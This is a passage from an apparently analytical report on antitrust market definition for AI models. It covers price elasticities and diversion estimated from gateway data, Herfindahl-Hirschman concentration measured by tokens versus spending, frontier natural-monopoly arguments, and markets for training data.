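The elasticity in this example is for one host of one open-weight model. Taken literally, the test would make that host a relevant market by itself at any margin below 85%. Yet some of these models had more than 20 hosts offering the same weights, and OpenRouter customers can switch hosts without rewriting any software.

The numbers are also inconsistent. At an elasticity of −1.11, a host maximizes its profit at a 90% margin. A host that earned only 60% should already have raised its price, and a host with 20 rivals is unlikely to earn 90%. Either hosts were charging less than they could, or customers are more sensitive to price than the estimate implies.

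Part of the gap may arise because the regression uses day-to-day price differences, whereas the test concerns a lasting increase. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers on OpenRouter take five and a half weeks to complete half of their eventual switching between models, because they have to test the new model and adapt their software. Changing hosts should be quicker, but a company may still want to check a new host's reliability and its rules on data. If the daily figures captured only half of the eventual switching, a 5% price rise would lose about 11% of sales, and a single host would fail the test at any margin above 40%.

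By contrast, the response to price under automatic routing probably exaggerates how readily customers would leave a host they had signed up with directly. Unless a customer picks a host, OpenRouter picks one, and it takes price into account. A host that cuts its price may therefore gain traffic without any customer deciding to switch. For sales through OpenRouter the response is real, since a host that charges more does lose business.

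Busy periods can also distort estimates of how customers respond to price. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts sold slightly fewer tokens. Customers are unlikely to prefer slower hosts, and the researchers think this is because hosts slow down when many customers use them. If hosts also charge more at busy times, high prices will coincide with high sales, and customers will look less sensitive to price than they are.

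The analyst also needs an elasticity for the whole candidate market. If one firm owned every host of a model, customers could escape a price rise only by changing models or buying fewer tokens, so the firm would lose a smaller share of its sales than a single host does today. The −1.11 figure therefore probably overstates the response for any wider group measured over the same few days, and the analyst can't use it to decide how wide the group should be.

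### Newer estimates that compare models

Two studies from 2026 address the question more directly by examining substitution between models. Both rely on OpenRouter data, and both had trouble finding useful price changes. Lisk found that individual models' prices barely moved between August 2025 and February 2026, so he sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and tracked the average price customers paid in each. He estimated a group's elasticity at −0.78, assuming that OpenRouter's tokens made up half of the whole market. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and changing the share to two thirds moved it to −1.10.

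Zhang and colleagues followed individual models from February 2024 to October 2026. Their main estimate implies a price elasticity of about −0.7 for a typical model. They warn that this estimate comes largely from comparing expensive models with cheap ones, so any quality that benchmarks miss would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Their other methods gave elasticities as strong as about −2.

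| Estimate | Whose price rises | Elasticity | Sales lost after a 5% rise | Margin above which the rise loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One host of one open-weight model | −1.11 | 5.6% | 85% |
| Lisk | One developer's models in one group | −0.78 | 3.9% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, main estimate | One model | About −0.7 | 3.5% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest estimate | One model | About −2 | 10% | 45% |

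"None" means that the price rise would be profitable at any margin. Even a firm with no costs could lose 4.8% of its sales before the rise became unprofitable. On the two lowest estimates, every popular model would be its own market, which is as hard to believe as a single-host market. With an elasticity of −2, a model with a 60% margin would not be a market by itself. The higher figures come partly from assuming that developers set their most profitable prices, so they can't be used as an independent check on that assumption.

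An average measure of demand can also combine customers with very different needs. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic but adds that companies with critical tasks will pay high prices while hobbyists look for cheap models. If developers could charge the two groups different prices, each group would need its own price test.

### Where the lost customers go

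The diversion version of the test needs evidence on customers' second choices. Lisk's main finding is that when one closed-weight product became more expensive, customers moved mostly to other closed-weight products, and users of open-weight models likewise stayed mostly with open weights. The response to a price change was about 15 times as strong within each group as between the groups.

Lisk's estimates imply that if the price rose for a product with a tenth of all closed-weight tokens, about 85% of the tokens it lost would go to other closed-weight models. A sole seller of closed-weight models would easily pass the diversion test. But Lisk chose the two groups, open-weight and closed-weight, in advance, so his method could not have shown that another division, such as coding versus conversation, mattered more. He also inferred switching from market shares and the number of rivals rather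 than observing it. Open-weight models' share of traffic on Vercel's gateway jumped in the summer of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a firm divide between the groups unless most of the increase came from new work.

The price gap between open-weight and closed-weight models raises the same question. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87 to 90% less than closed-weight models with the same benchmark scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Nagle and Yue, also analyzing OpenRouter, found average prices per million tokens of 23 cents for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's explanation that companies build whole systems around a closed model and would find it costly to switch.

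Two products can be in the same market despite a large price gap, just as expensive and cheap hotels can compete if enough guests hesitate between them. The test depends on whether a further 5% increase in closed-weight prices would make many more customers switch to open-weight models. Past prices provide little evidence of this because developers seldom changed them. Closed-weight prices changed in only 1.8% of the weekly observations that Demirer and colleagues collected, compared with 5.5% for open-weight prices. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

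New releases provide more evidence of how users switch between models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both gained many users at launch with no visible fall in the use of other leading models, so they seem to have attracted mostly new work. Grok Code Fast 1 was also free in a popular coding app.

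A customer who moves to a better Claude model at the same price has not revealed what they would do if every Claude model became more expensive, so the Claude launch does not show that Anthropic's models had no close rivals. The researchers also looked at only 20 days on either side of each launch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over a full year, newer models from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of the share that a typical frontier model lost. The developer's own newer models accounted for a tenth of the loss, or about a third when the researchers allowed a developer's models to compete more closely with one another.

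OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, which showed more directly how customers respond to price. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Most of the share they gained came from other developers' models. The programmer Willison (2026) reported that Luna's price had fallen from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, and he moved one of his sites to it from a Google model.

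This is good evidence that OpenAI's cheaper models compete with those of other developers, but it is harder to estimate an elasticity from it. The two models were new and would have gained users anyway, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at its list price, grew only 1.1-fold. Average daily use was even higher after the discounts ended, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to a few very large customers. A deep temporary discount may also attract people who would not have switched models over a 5% price difference.

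Customers who already use several suppliers can respond to a price rise more quickly. On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues think the companies were experimenting with the others. Azure's widely used models at the time all came from OpenAI, so many companies' second model probably came from the same supplier as their first.

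### Testing free chatbots by quality

In the quality version of the test, the sole owner of all general-purpose chatbots might lower the daily message limit, show more advertisements or answer with a smaller model. The candidate market passes if the owner would save or earn more from the change than it would lose from users leaving.

The critical loss has the same form as before. Suppose a free user brings in $2 a month from advertising and later subscriptions, and costs $1 to serve. Switching to a smaller model saves 10 cents per user. The owner's profit per user rises from $1 to $1.10, so it can lose up to 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%, of its users before its total profit falls. That threshold would be lower if the remaining users also sent fewer messages and saw fewer advertisements.

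The calculation is uninformative when a free user costs more than they bring in. Losing that user would raise profit, so every candidate market would pass, however narrow. A developer that accepts such losses presumably expects a later benefit from its users, such as data, subscriptions or habit. The analyst has to value that benefit, and the figure will be open to dispute.

A small fall in quality is also hard to define. Someone planning a holiday may not notice a 5% lower benchmark score, but it may be a serious problem for someone debugging software. Measurable changes, such as those in speed, are easier to handle. In the OpenRouter data, a host whose answers took 10% longer to start served about 1.3% fewer tokens. Chatbot companies could produce similar figures from their own records of outages, new message limits and changes to the default model.

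If the price of a $20 subscription rises, some subscribers will switch to the free version of the same chatbot. An analyst who tests subscriptions alone would count them as lost customers. A sole owner of both versions would lose their fees but keep them as users, and it could discourage them from switching by making the free version worse at the same time.

### When today's price is the wrong starting point

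The critical loss formula also shows how the cellophane fallacy arises. A firm that has already set its most profitable price has a margin m of 1/e, where e is the elasticity of demand for its product, so a further price rise of X loses a share X/m of its sales. This is always more than the critical loss, X/(X + m). At a margin of 60%, for example, a 5% rise loses 8.3% of sales, but the rise is unprofitable if the firm loses more than 7.7%. The firm will therefore fail the test for being a market by itself, even if it is a monopolist.

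An analyst could roughly estimate the competitive price of an open-weight model from what independent hosts charge for it. For a closed-weight model, the nearest comparison is often a different model. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in early 2025, it charged 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) argues from this gap that OpenAI's price reflected market power and not cost.

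The gap suggests that o1 sold for well above the cost of running it, but is weaker evidence of what a competitive price would have been. R1 was a different model with its own running costs, and DeepSeek appears to accept low margins. A developer also has to recover what it spent on training, including on failed models, and has little time to do so. Zhang and colleagues find that a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. A margin of 60 or even 90% over running costs can therefore exist in a competitive market.

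Prices may also be too low for the test. If the elasticity of demand is smaller than 1 in size, a seller that raises its price earns more revenue while serving fewer tokens, so a firm interested only in this year's profit would keep raising it. Lisk suggests that developers charge less than they could to attract users, collect usage data and get customers to build around their models. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* likewise interprets simple per-token pricing as a sign that developers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. At such prices, a seller that charged 5% more would lose few customers, and the test would draw markets too narrowly. Correcting only for the cellophane fallacy could make this error worse.

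### Raising prices while they are falling

In most industries, an analyst can assume that next year's price will be roughly the same as today's. For AI models, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. At that rate, holding prices constant for two weeks is equivalent to a 5% increase. Almost all of the decline comes from new models that do more for the same money, while the prices of models already on sale mostly stay the same.

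A sole seller could make customers worse off without changing its prices by releasing its next model a few weeks later than competition would have forced it to. An analyst can adapt the price test by asking whether that delay would be profitable. The seller would gain from postponing launch costs and selling the old model for longer, but would lose sales to customers who switched to products outside the candidate market.

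Prices may fall at different rates in different candidate markets. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagships. These estimates are based on 62 price records, and Du sorted the models into tiers by price. A flagship that became much cheaper would have dropped into a lower tier, so the method misses some of the decline.

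### What a proper test would need

A convincing test would follow the same customers across all their suppliers for a year or more. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on inference. It also leaves out most large companies with negotiated contracts, whose actual prices are confidential. The analyst would need those contracts and the losing suppliers' bids. Developers would have to supply their running costs in enough detail to show how much they save when they serve fewer tokens, and how else they would use the chips.

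The records should include events that forced customers to choose again. Developers typically shut a model down 16 months after releasing it, and what its remaining users adopt next is evidence of their second choice. But by then the model has about 1% of its peak share of revenue, and the users who stayed are unlikely to be typical. Outages and sudden limits on access affect a broader group, though for a shorter time.

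Lasting price rises on leading models would be even better evidence, but they have been rare. Willison noted that Google scheduled one for 1 December 2026, when the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were due to double, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. Because Google announced the date in advance, some customers may have prepared to leave or never built anything that relied on the lower price. A doubling is also far larger than the 5% rise used in the test. But an authority with access to customers' accounts could still see who stayed, who moved to Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen and who went to another developer.

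## Measuring market shares and market power among model developers

After an authority defines a market, it calculates each firm's share. For AI models, the shares depend on whether the authority counts revenue, tokens or downloads. A developer with expensive models may earn most of the revenue while processing a minority of the tokens, and one that gives its models away may have millions of downloads and almost no revenue.

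### The concentration index and its thresholds

Authorities summarise the shares in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Five firms with 20% each score 2,000, but if one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, the score is 4,000.

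When firms with shares a and b merge, they contribute (a + b)² to the HHI instead of a² + b², so it rises by 2ab. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. A merger between firms with 10% and 6% of the market adds 120 points, so the agencies would presume it harmful if the resulting HHI were above 1,800. The firms can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that new rivals would soon enter.

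These thresholds apply only to mergers. In a monopolisation case, an American court looks at the accused firm's own share and at whether its power is likely to last.

### One gateway in July 2026

Market shares on Vercel's gateway depend heavily on whether they are measured in tokens or spending. In July 2026, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens but only 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens and 65.1% of spending, because its tokens cost on average 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. Rounded to 30% and 65%, Anthropic's share adds 900 points to an HHI based on tokens and 4,225 points to one based on spending. The second figure is more than twice the 1,800 threshold, even without counting other developers.

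The other shares that Vercel published allow a rough estimate of the HHI for the whole gateway. DeepSeek had about a quarter of the tokens, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%, and every other developer had less than Google. The HHI for tokens was therefore between about 1,750 and 2,050, which could be above or below the threshold. The HHI for spending was at least 4,400.

If Anthropic bought a small rival with 0.8% of spending on the gateway, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) would rise by more than 100 points (2 × 65 × 0.8 = 104). If the authority measured shares by tokens instead, the rival would need about 1.7% for the same effect.

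These figures also depend on the market boundary. If the price test had limited the market to closed-weight models, Anthropic's share would rise to about 47% of tokens and 71% of spending. Databricks, which runs another gateway, charts the shares of closed and open models separately, so a developer can look far larger than it would in a combined chart.

Vercel's gateway data cover only part of the market, because many large companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud company. Vercel also values every request at the published list price, so its figures do not reflect private discounts. Its open-weight figures cover only four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

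The shares also went out of date quickly. The table combines the July figures with figures for earlier months from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and for August from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
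| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The token share had passed 70% by mid-October, heise online (2026) reported. A six-month merger review that began with April's figures would have ended in a very different market.

### Revenue

Revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay, so it captures differences in quality that a count of tokens misses. This is why the European Commission's 1997 notice on market definition preferred to measure sales by value where products differ. But free chatbots bring in little revenue, and the developer of an open-weight model usually earns nothing when a company runs the model itself or buys access from an independent host. Google also builds Gemini into its search engine and office software, and any split of that income between the model and the rest of the product is partly arbitrary.

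Sales through cloud companies also make market shares harder to measure. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon passes part of it to Anthropic, one analyst may credit Anthropic with the full $100 and another with only the part it received. An authority has to apply the same rule to every developer, or it will overstate the share of those that sell through cloud companies.

Different groups of customers also favour different developers. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed chief information officers at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. It found that OpenAI took about 56% of the companies' spending on models, and that 78% of them used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. The survey is older than Vercel's July data, and large corporations may buy differently from the software makers that use a gateway.

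The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers together account for about 88% of American companies' paid access to models. Even if the three had equal shares, the HHI would be at least 2,580. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit from worry about this concentration.

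OpenAI is far ahead among American consumers who pay for AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million people to study subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of these people paid at least one of the four and 2.4% paid OpenAI, so about 83% of paying consumers were OpenAI customers, though some also paid a rival. Only 0.5% of all consumers paid Anthropic, whose models account for the most spending on Vercel's gateway.

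### Tokens

Token counts measure how much customers use a model, including customers who pay very little. However, the amount of work a token represents varies between models, because developers split text into tokens in different ways and some models produce long chains of reasoning before a short answer. A model that uses more tokens for the same task can therefore gain share by this measure without doing more for its customers.

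AI agents have made the problem worse. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, sending the same instructions and files each time. In October 2026, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Much of the difference comes from repeated text, which hosts can store and process cheaply. An output token cost customers on average 28 times as much as a stored input token.

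Agents use many tokens per request, so a developer whose models are popular with agents will have a much larger share of tokens than of requests. On OpenRouter, open-weight models accounted for 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, while closed-weight models accounted for almost three quarters of spending. An analyst could reduce the distortion in token shares by counting only output tokens, or by counting completed tasks if developers kept comparable records.

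Earlier figures from the same service show a similar gap but a different leader. Nagle and Yue found that closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. At the average prices they calculated for closed and open models, that is roughly 97% of spending.

OpenRouter's public totals also omit some of its own traffic. Customers can connect an account they already hold with a developer, and according to AIMultiple's *LLM market share*, the platform's usage statistics exclude their tokens. Large companies with negotiated prices are the most likely to have such accounts.

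### Downloads and web traffic

Download counts include models that revenue figures leave out. Hugging Face recorded 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Over that period, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their combined share of downloads, partly to developers unaffiliated with any company. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

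Download counts are good evidence of which open models developers are trying, but poor evidence of how much they use them. An automated system may inflate the count by downloading the same files every time a server restarts. Small models attract many downloads because they run on ordinary computers. Closed-weight models such as Claude have no downloads, so download counts cannot be used to compare them with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

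Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measures of open models "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on companies that specialise in hosting such models, because Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to publish how much of their hosted usage goes to open models. A competition authority could fill one of the largest gaps in the data by requiring the cloud companies to disclose those figures.

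Web traffic is most useful for measuring the market shares of consumer chatbots. Musk's companies used it in their 2025 complaint to put ChatGPT's share at about 80%. Ten months later, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT, which still had more than a billion monthly users. The 80% and below-50% figures may not measure the same thing, so the actual decline could be smaller.

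Counting website visits leaves out people who use a phone app or an assistant built into another product, which probably understates Gemini's reach on Android phones. It also treats a ten-second visit the same as an hour of work. OpenAI's share of paying consumers was far higher than ChatGPT's reported share two months later, which suggests that many users of rival chatbots don't pay.

### Models that firms run for themselves

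None of the four measures captures a bank's use of an open-weight model on its own computers. The bank may have downloaded the model long ago, it pays no one per token, and its employees use the model without visiting a public website. Surveys are probably the best way to find such use. If self-hosting belongs in the market, leaving it out overstates the shares of the developers that sell tokens.

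A developer's use of its own models has a similar effect but is usually much larger. Suppose developer A sells 40 of the 100 units of inference that outside customers buy, and developer B sells the other 60. A also uses 100 units to run its own chatbot. A has 40% of sales, but 70% of all the inference that the two firms produce. The 70% figure is the better guide if A would respond to higher token prices by shifting capacity from its chatbot to outside customers, and the 40% figure is better if A would never do so.

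The same choice affects Google, which uses Gemini to write answers above its search results. In doing so, Gemini generates an enormous number of tokens that no one buys. An authority measuring shares by token sales might exclude those tokens from Google's share but still treat the capacity used to generate them as a sign that Google could expand quickly.

### Concentration by use and changes of leader

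A developer can have a modest share overall and still dominate a particular use. Demirer and colleagues calculated the HHI for different uses on OpenRouter, based on tokens used during 2025. Translation had an HHI of almost 8,000, which would require one firm to have a share of nearly 90%. Programming, health and marketing each had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as a market with two or three equal firms. The HHI for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different uses.

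The researchers stress that these categories are not antitrust markets. Translation had some of the lowest prices per token on the platform, and many other models can translate, so customers could probably switch if the leading model became expensive. In programming, customers used more capable models, and fewer alternatives may have been good enough. Market power could therefore be greater in programming than in translation, even though programming had a lower HHI.

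Leadership also changed often. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point. Anthropic peaked at about 50% early in the year, and Google reached just over 40% after it released new Gemini models. None of the ten most popular models in December had been available in February.

Models turned over even faster in 2026. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported that models on Vercel had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. A court might see this as proof that no leader's position is secure.

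A developer can replace its own model every few months and keep its customers. In programming on OpenRouter, the leading model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then 4 and 4.5, all from Anthropic, before xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took over. On Vercel, 81% of July's tokens ran on models added in the previous six months, yet Anthropic had taken more than 60% of spending in every month Vercel measured. Google's share of tokens, by contrast, fell from almost 40% in April to 11% in July. Turnover among developers was much greater for cheap models than for expensive ones. It is better evidence about market power than turnover among models.

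Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks because of US export controls and returned on 1 July. Its daily use soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Many earlier users had apparently found a substitute, though some may have switched to another Claude model, since Anthropic still received 61% of spending in June.

### Does the frontier tend towards monopoly?

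Current market shares cannot show whether competition will last. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than two or more could. Railways and electricity grids are the usual examples, because a second network would duplicate a huge fixed cost.

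The main fixed cost of an AI model is training, and each extra answer costs little by comparison. Suppose training a frontier model costs $3 billion and running it costs 40 cents per million tokens. If customers want 2 quadrillion tokens over the model's life, a single developer serving them all spends $1.90 per million, including training. Two developers that split the demand equally each spend $3.40. A developer with more customers than its rivals can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model, which brings in still more customers.

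The advantage shrinks if demand grows faster than training costs. With ten times as many tokens in the same example, one developer would spend 55 cents per million and two would spend 70 cents. Vipra and Korinek's argument therefore depends on training costs continuing to rise as developers compete for the frontier. It is also weaker if customers want different models for different tasks, because the extra spending on a second model then gives them something the first doesn't offer.

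In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers but saw a risk that the market would tip towards one of them. They also worried that a leader could extend its power to the applications built on its model. They wanted authorities to keep the market open to challengers, so evidence about entry is especially important.

The number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. But 75 of the 85 developed open-weight models, and the number of closed-weight developers stayed at ten from April. Many of the new entrants offered smaller or adapted models, so the total is a poor measure of how many firms can afford to compete at the frontier.

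Meta's entry is stronger evidence that a newcomer can still catch up. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes as Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and a start-up might not be able to do the same. Patience also notes that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force, so it may struggle to turn a good model into market share.

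Falling prices are harder to reconcile with monopoly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 1,000-fold in two years. On OpenRouter, the average price per token dropped 84% between early January and late November 2026, though much of the drop came from customers moving to cheaper models and agents sending more repeated text.

Prices did not fall equally across developers. Anthropic's average price on Vercel rose from 3.4 times that of other developers in June to 4.4 times in July, partly because Fable 5 returned. Vercel concludes that price competition is concentrated "in the part of the market with the least money in it". This pattern is consistent with strong competition for routine work and much weaker competition for the hardest tasks. The price gap doesn't prove that Anthropic has market power, since a better model may cost more to train and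 run.

Patience argues that open-weight models don't need a large market share to set frontier prices, because customers can threaten to switch to them. That threat is credible only if the open models are good enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models were about four months behind closed ones in September. It also finds that the length of the tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, the gap would close.

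Nagle and Yue found that open models caught up within 13 weeks in 2025, which would mean the gap has since widened. But the two figures may not be comparable, because Nagle and Yue compared benchmark scores, while Mozilla's estimate uses the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI. A four-month delay may be unimportant to a company that uses a model to sort customer emails, but decisive for one that competes to find security flaws first.

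Consumers seem especially willing to switch. Egan and colleagues report that only 20 to 45% of subscribers to the major AI services were still paying the same provider a year later. They estimate that consumers care more about having some AI service than about which one, and that the services are becoming closer substitutes. OpenAI could therefore have most paying subscribers and still lose many of them if it raised its price. The researchers add that a developer could gain lasting power by building a model that rivals could not match in quality.

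The evidence so far fits a small group of competing frontier developers better than a natural monopoly. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, separates the cost of entry from the similarity of models. If training stays expensive but the models become interchangeable, he expects a market like crude oil, with a few huge firms selling much the same product. Concentration would be high, but each firm's power over price could be limited. If training stays expensive and the models remain different, the leading developers would have much more power.

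### Replacing shares with a wider assessment

Because the usual measures give such different results, some scholars want authorities to rely on them less. Thomas proposes a single analysis for markets with poor data. An authority using it to investigate a merger between two developers might ask directly how many customers treat them as their first and second choices, and whether others could replace the lost competition. It would not first need to decide whether tokens or dollars are the right unit.

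Aoki (2026), who works at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a dashboard of six separate indices in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*. One measures market power, and the others measure how easily firms enter and grow, how much they innovate, how often their market positions change, how readily customers switch and whether firms can obtain essential inputs. The weight of each index would vary between technologies and over time.

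Vercel's figures give mixed evidence of Anthropic's market power. Its high prices and a share of spending that has changed little from month to month suggest market power. But customers can change models by editing one line of code, new models arrive constantly, and Moonshot and Z.ai have begun to win sales at higher prices than DeepSeek charges. The figures don't cover access to chips or data. An antitrust authority would be much less worried if it gave most weight to ease of switching rather than to stable spending.

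Both proposals therefore make decisions harder to predict. A company planning a merger can calculate 2ab before signing, but it cannot know how an official will weigh six indices a year later. Broad discretion also makes it harder for a court to check whether the authority has treated similar firms alike. American judges still expect a plaintiff to identify a market, because the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may harm competition in a "line of commerce".

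However, the HHI is less predictable than it looks when the two sides can choose whether to measure market shares by tokens or spending. An authority could make its decisions more predictable by announcing in advance which unit it will use for each kind of product. It could then apply the usual presumption when every reasonable measure puts a merger above the thresholds, and turn to the wider assessment when the measures conflict. On Vercel's figures, if Anthropic bought a developer with 5% of both tokens and spending, the merger would exceed the thresholds on either measure. If the target had 1% of each, only the measure based on spending would trigger the presumption.

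## Defining markets for training data

Developers buy data and sell tokens, so a dispute over data needs a relevant market separate from the one for tokens. "Training data" is too broad a market because different kinds of data are not always substitutes. A developer may train a model on both a newspaper archive and a set of graded programming exercises, but if it lost one, it could not make up for it with more of the other. An analyst therefore starts from what a particular kind of data does in training.

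### Six kinds of data

A model first learns language and general knowledge from a huge amount of text, most of which developers gather from public web pages with crawlers. Licensed archives, such as those of newspapers and picture agencies, add edited material that may be paywalled, along with permission to use it. Some archives are also useful after training, when a model looks up recent articles before it answers.

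Later stages of training use smaller, more expensive datasets. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write sample answers or choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those they wrote or chose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times in a practice environment, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. One environment might be a copy of an online shop where the model has to return a parcel, with a program that checks whether it succeeded. Records of users' conversations show what people ask for and where the model fails. Synthetic data is material that another model produced, such as thousands of worked solutions to mathematics problems.

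*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) instead sorts data into four categories by who controls it. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

| Kind of data | Main use in training | Radsch's category |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web text | Language and general knowledge | External public data |
| Licensed archives | Edited, recent or closed-off material | Third-party proprietary data |
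| Expert examples and feedback | Skill at particular tasks | Third-party, or first-party if the developer's staff write them |
| Practice environments | Learning by trial and error | Third-party, or first-party if the developer builds them |
| Users' interactions | Correcting faults, fitting the model to demand | First-party proprietary data |
| Synthetic data | Multiplying and reworking examples | Synthetic data |

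Radsch's categories help identify who could refuse a developer access to data. The use of the data is a better guide to market definition, since a developer that loses a supplier looks for other data that serves the same purpose. Radsch doubts that authorities should examine one market at a time. She argues that firms such as Google draw their power from combining several kinds of data across many services. An authority could partly answer this objection by first defining a market for each kind of data, then examining how a firm uses its strength in one market to strengthen its position in another.

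### Copies and complements

Unlike oil, training data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one buyer's use of it leaves no less for others. A publisher that licenses its archive to OpenAI can license the same archive to Google the next day, and both can train on all of it at once. Data becomes scarce only when a contract restricts access to it or its owner refuses to sell.

Some of the usual antitrust evidence is weaker for training data. An archive owner's share of past sales is a poor measure of how much it could supply, because it could serve every developer in the world for little more than the cost of sending the files. A developer's decision to license two archives is also weak evidence of whether they are substitutes, since the developer may want both.

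A developer sometimes values one dataset more because it has another. Hospital scans, for example, are far more useful alongside records of the patients' eventual diagnoses. Datasets like these are complements, and a merger between their owners can lower prices, whereas the usual worry is that mergers raise them. Suppose the scans and the records are useless without each other, copying them costs nothing, and the number of developers willing to buy the pair is 12 minus its total price in millions of dollars. Two separate owners would each charge $4 million, because neither considers how its price reduces the other's sales, and four developers would buy the pair at $8 million. A single owner would charge $6 million for the pair and sell it to six developers.

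A merger of complementary datasets can therefore lower prices. The pair would also fail the hypothetical monopolist test, because a sole owner starting from $8 million would want to charge less. But the same two datasets may be complements for one developer and substitutes for another. A start-up that can afford only one newspaper archive may not mind which it gets, while a frontier developer that trains on nearly everything available wants both. How much the second archive improves the model is a question about barriers to entry.

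### What a developer would switch to

Cheap copying also lowers the critical loss used in the price test, which is the share of sales a seller can lose before a price rise becomes unprofitable. It equals X / (X + m), where X is the price rise and m is the margin. An owner whose files are already in order earns a margin near 100% on each extra licence, so it can lose only 4.8% of its sales before a 5% price rise becomes unprofitable. A contractor that pays experts to write examples might have a margin of 40%, and could lose 11%.

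Such percentages are hard to apply when there are few buyers. An archive owner with ten equal customers loses a tenth of its sales when one leaves, so a uniform 5% price rise is profitable only if every customer stays. But owners usually negotiate data licences one at a time and in private, so they may be able to raise prices only for developers with no alternative. Those developers may then form a separate market.

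Crawled text usually has no price to raise. Developers pay to collect and clean it, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages. But website owners have begun to set terms. Radsch notes that Cloudflare, which routes about 20% of web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. If every site owner started to charge, developers could still use the copies they already hold. Those copies would limit the price of old pages but not of new ones, so the market could be limited to recent text. How far unlicensed crawling remains an alternative to paying also depends on copyright law.

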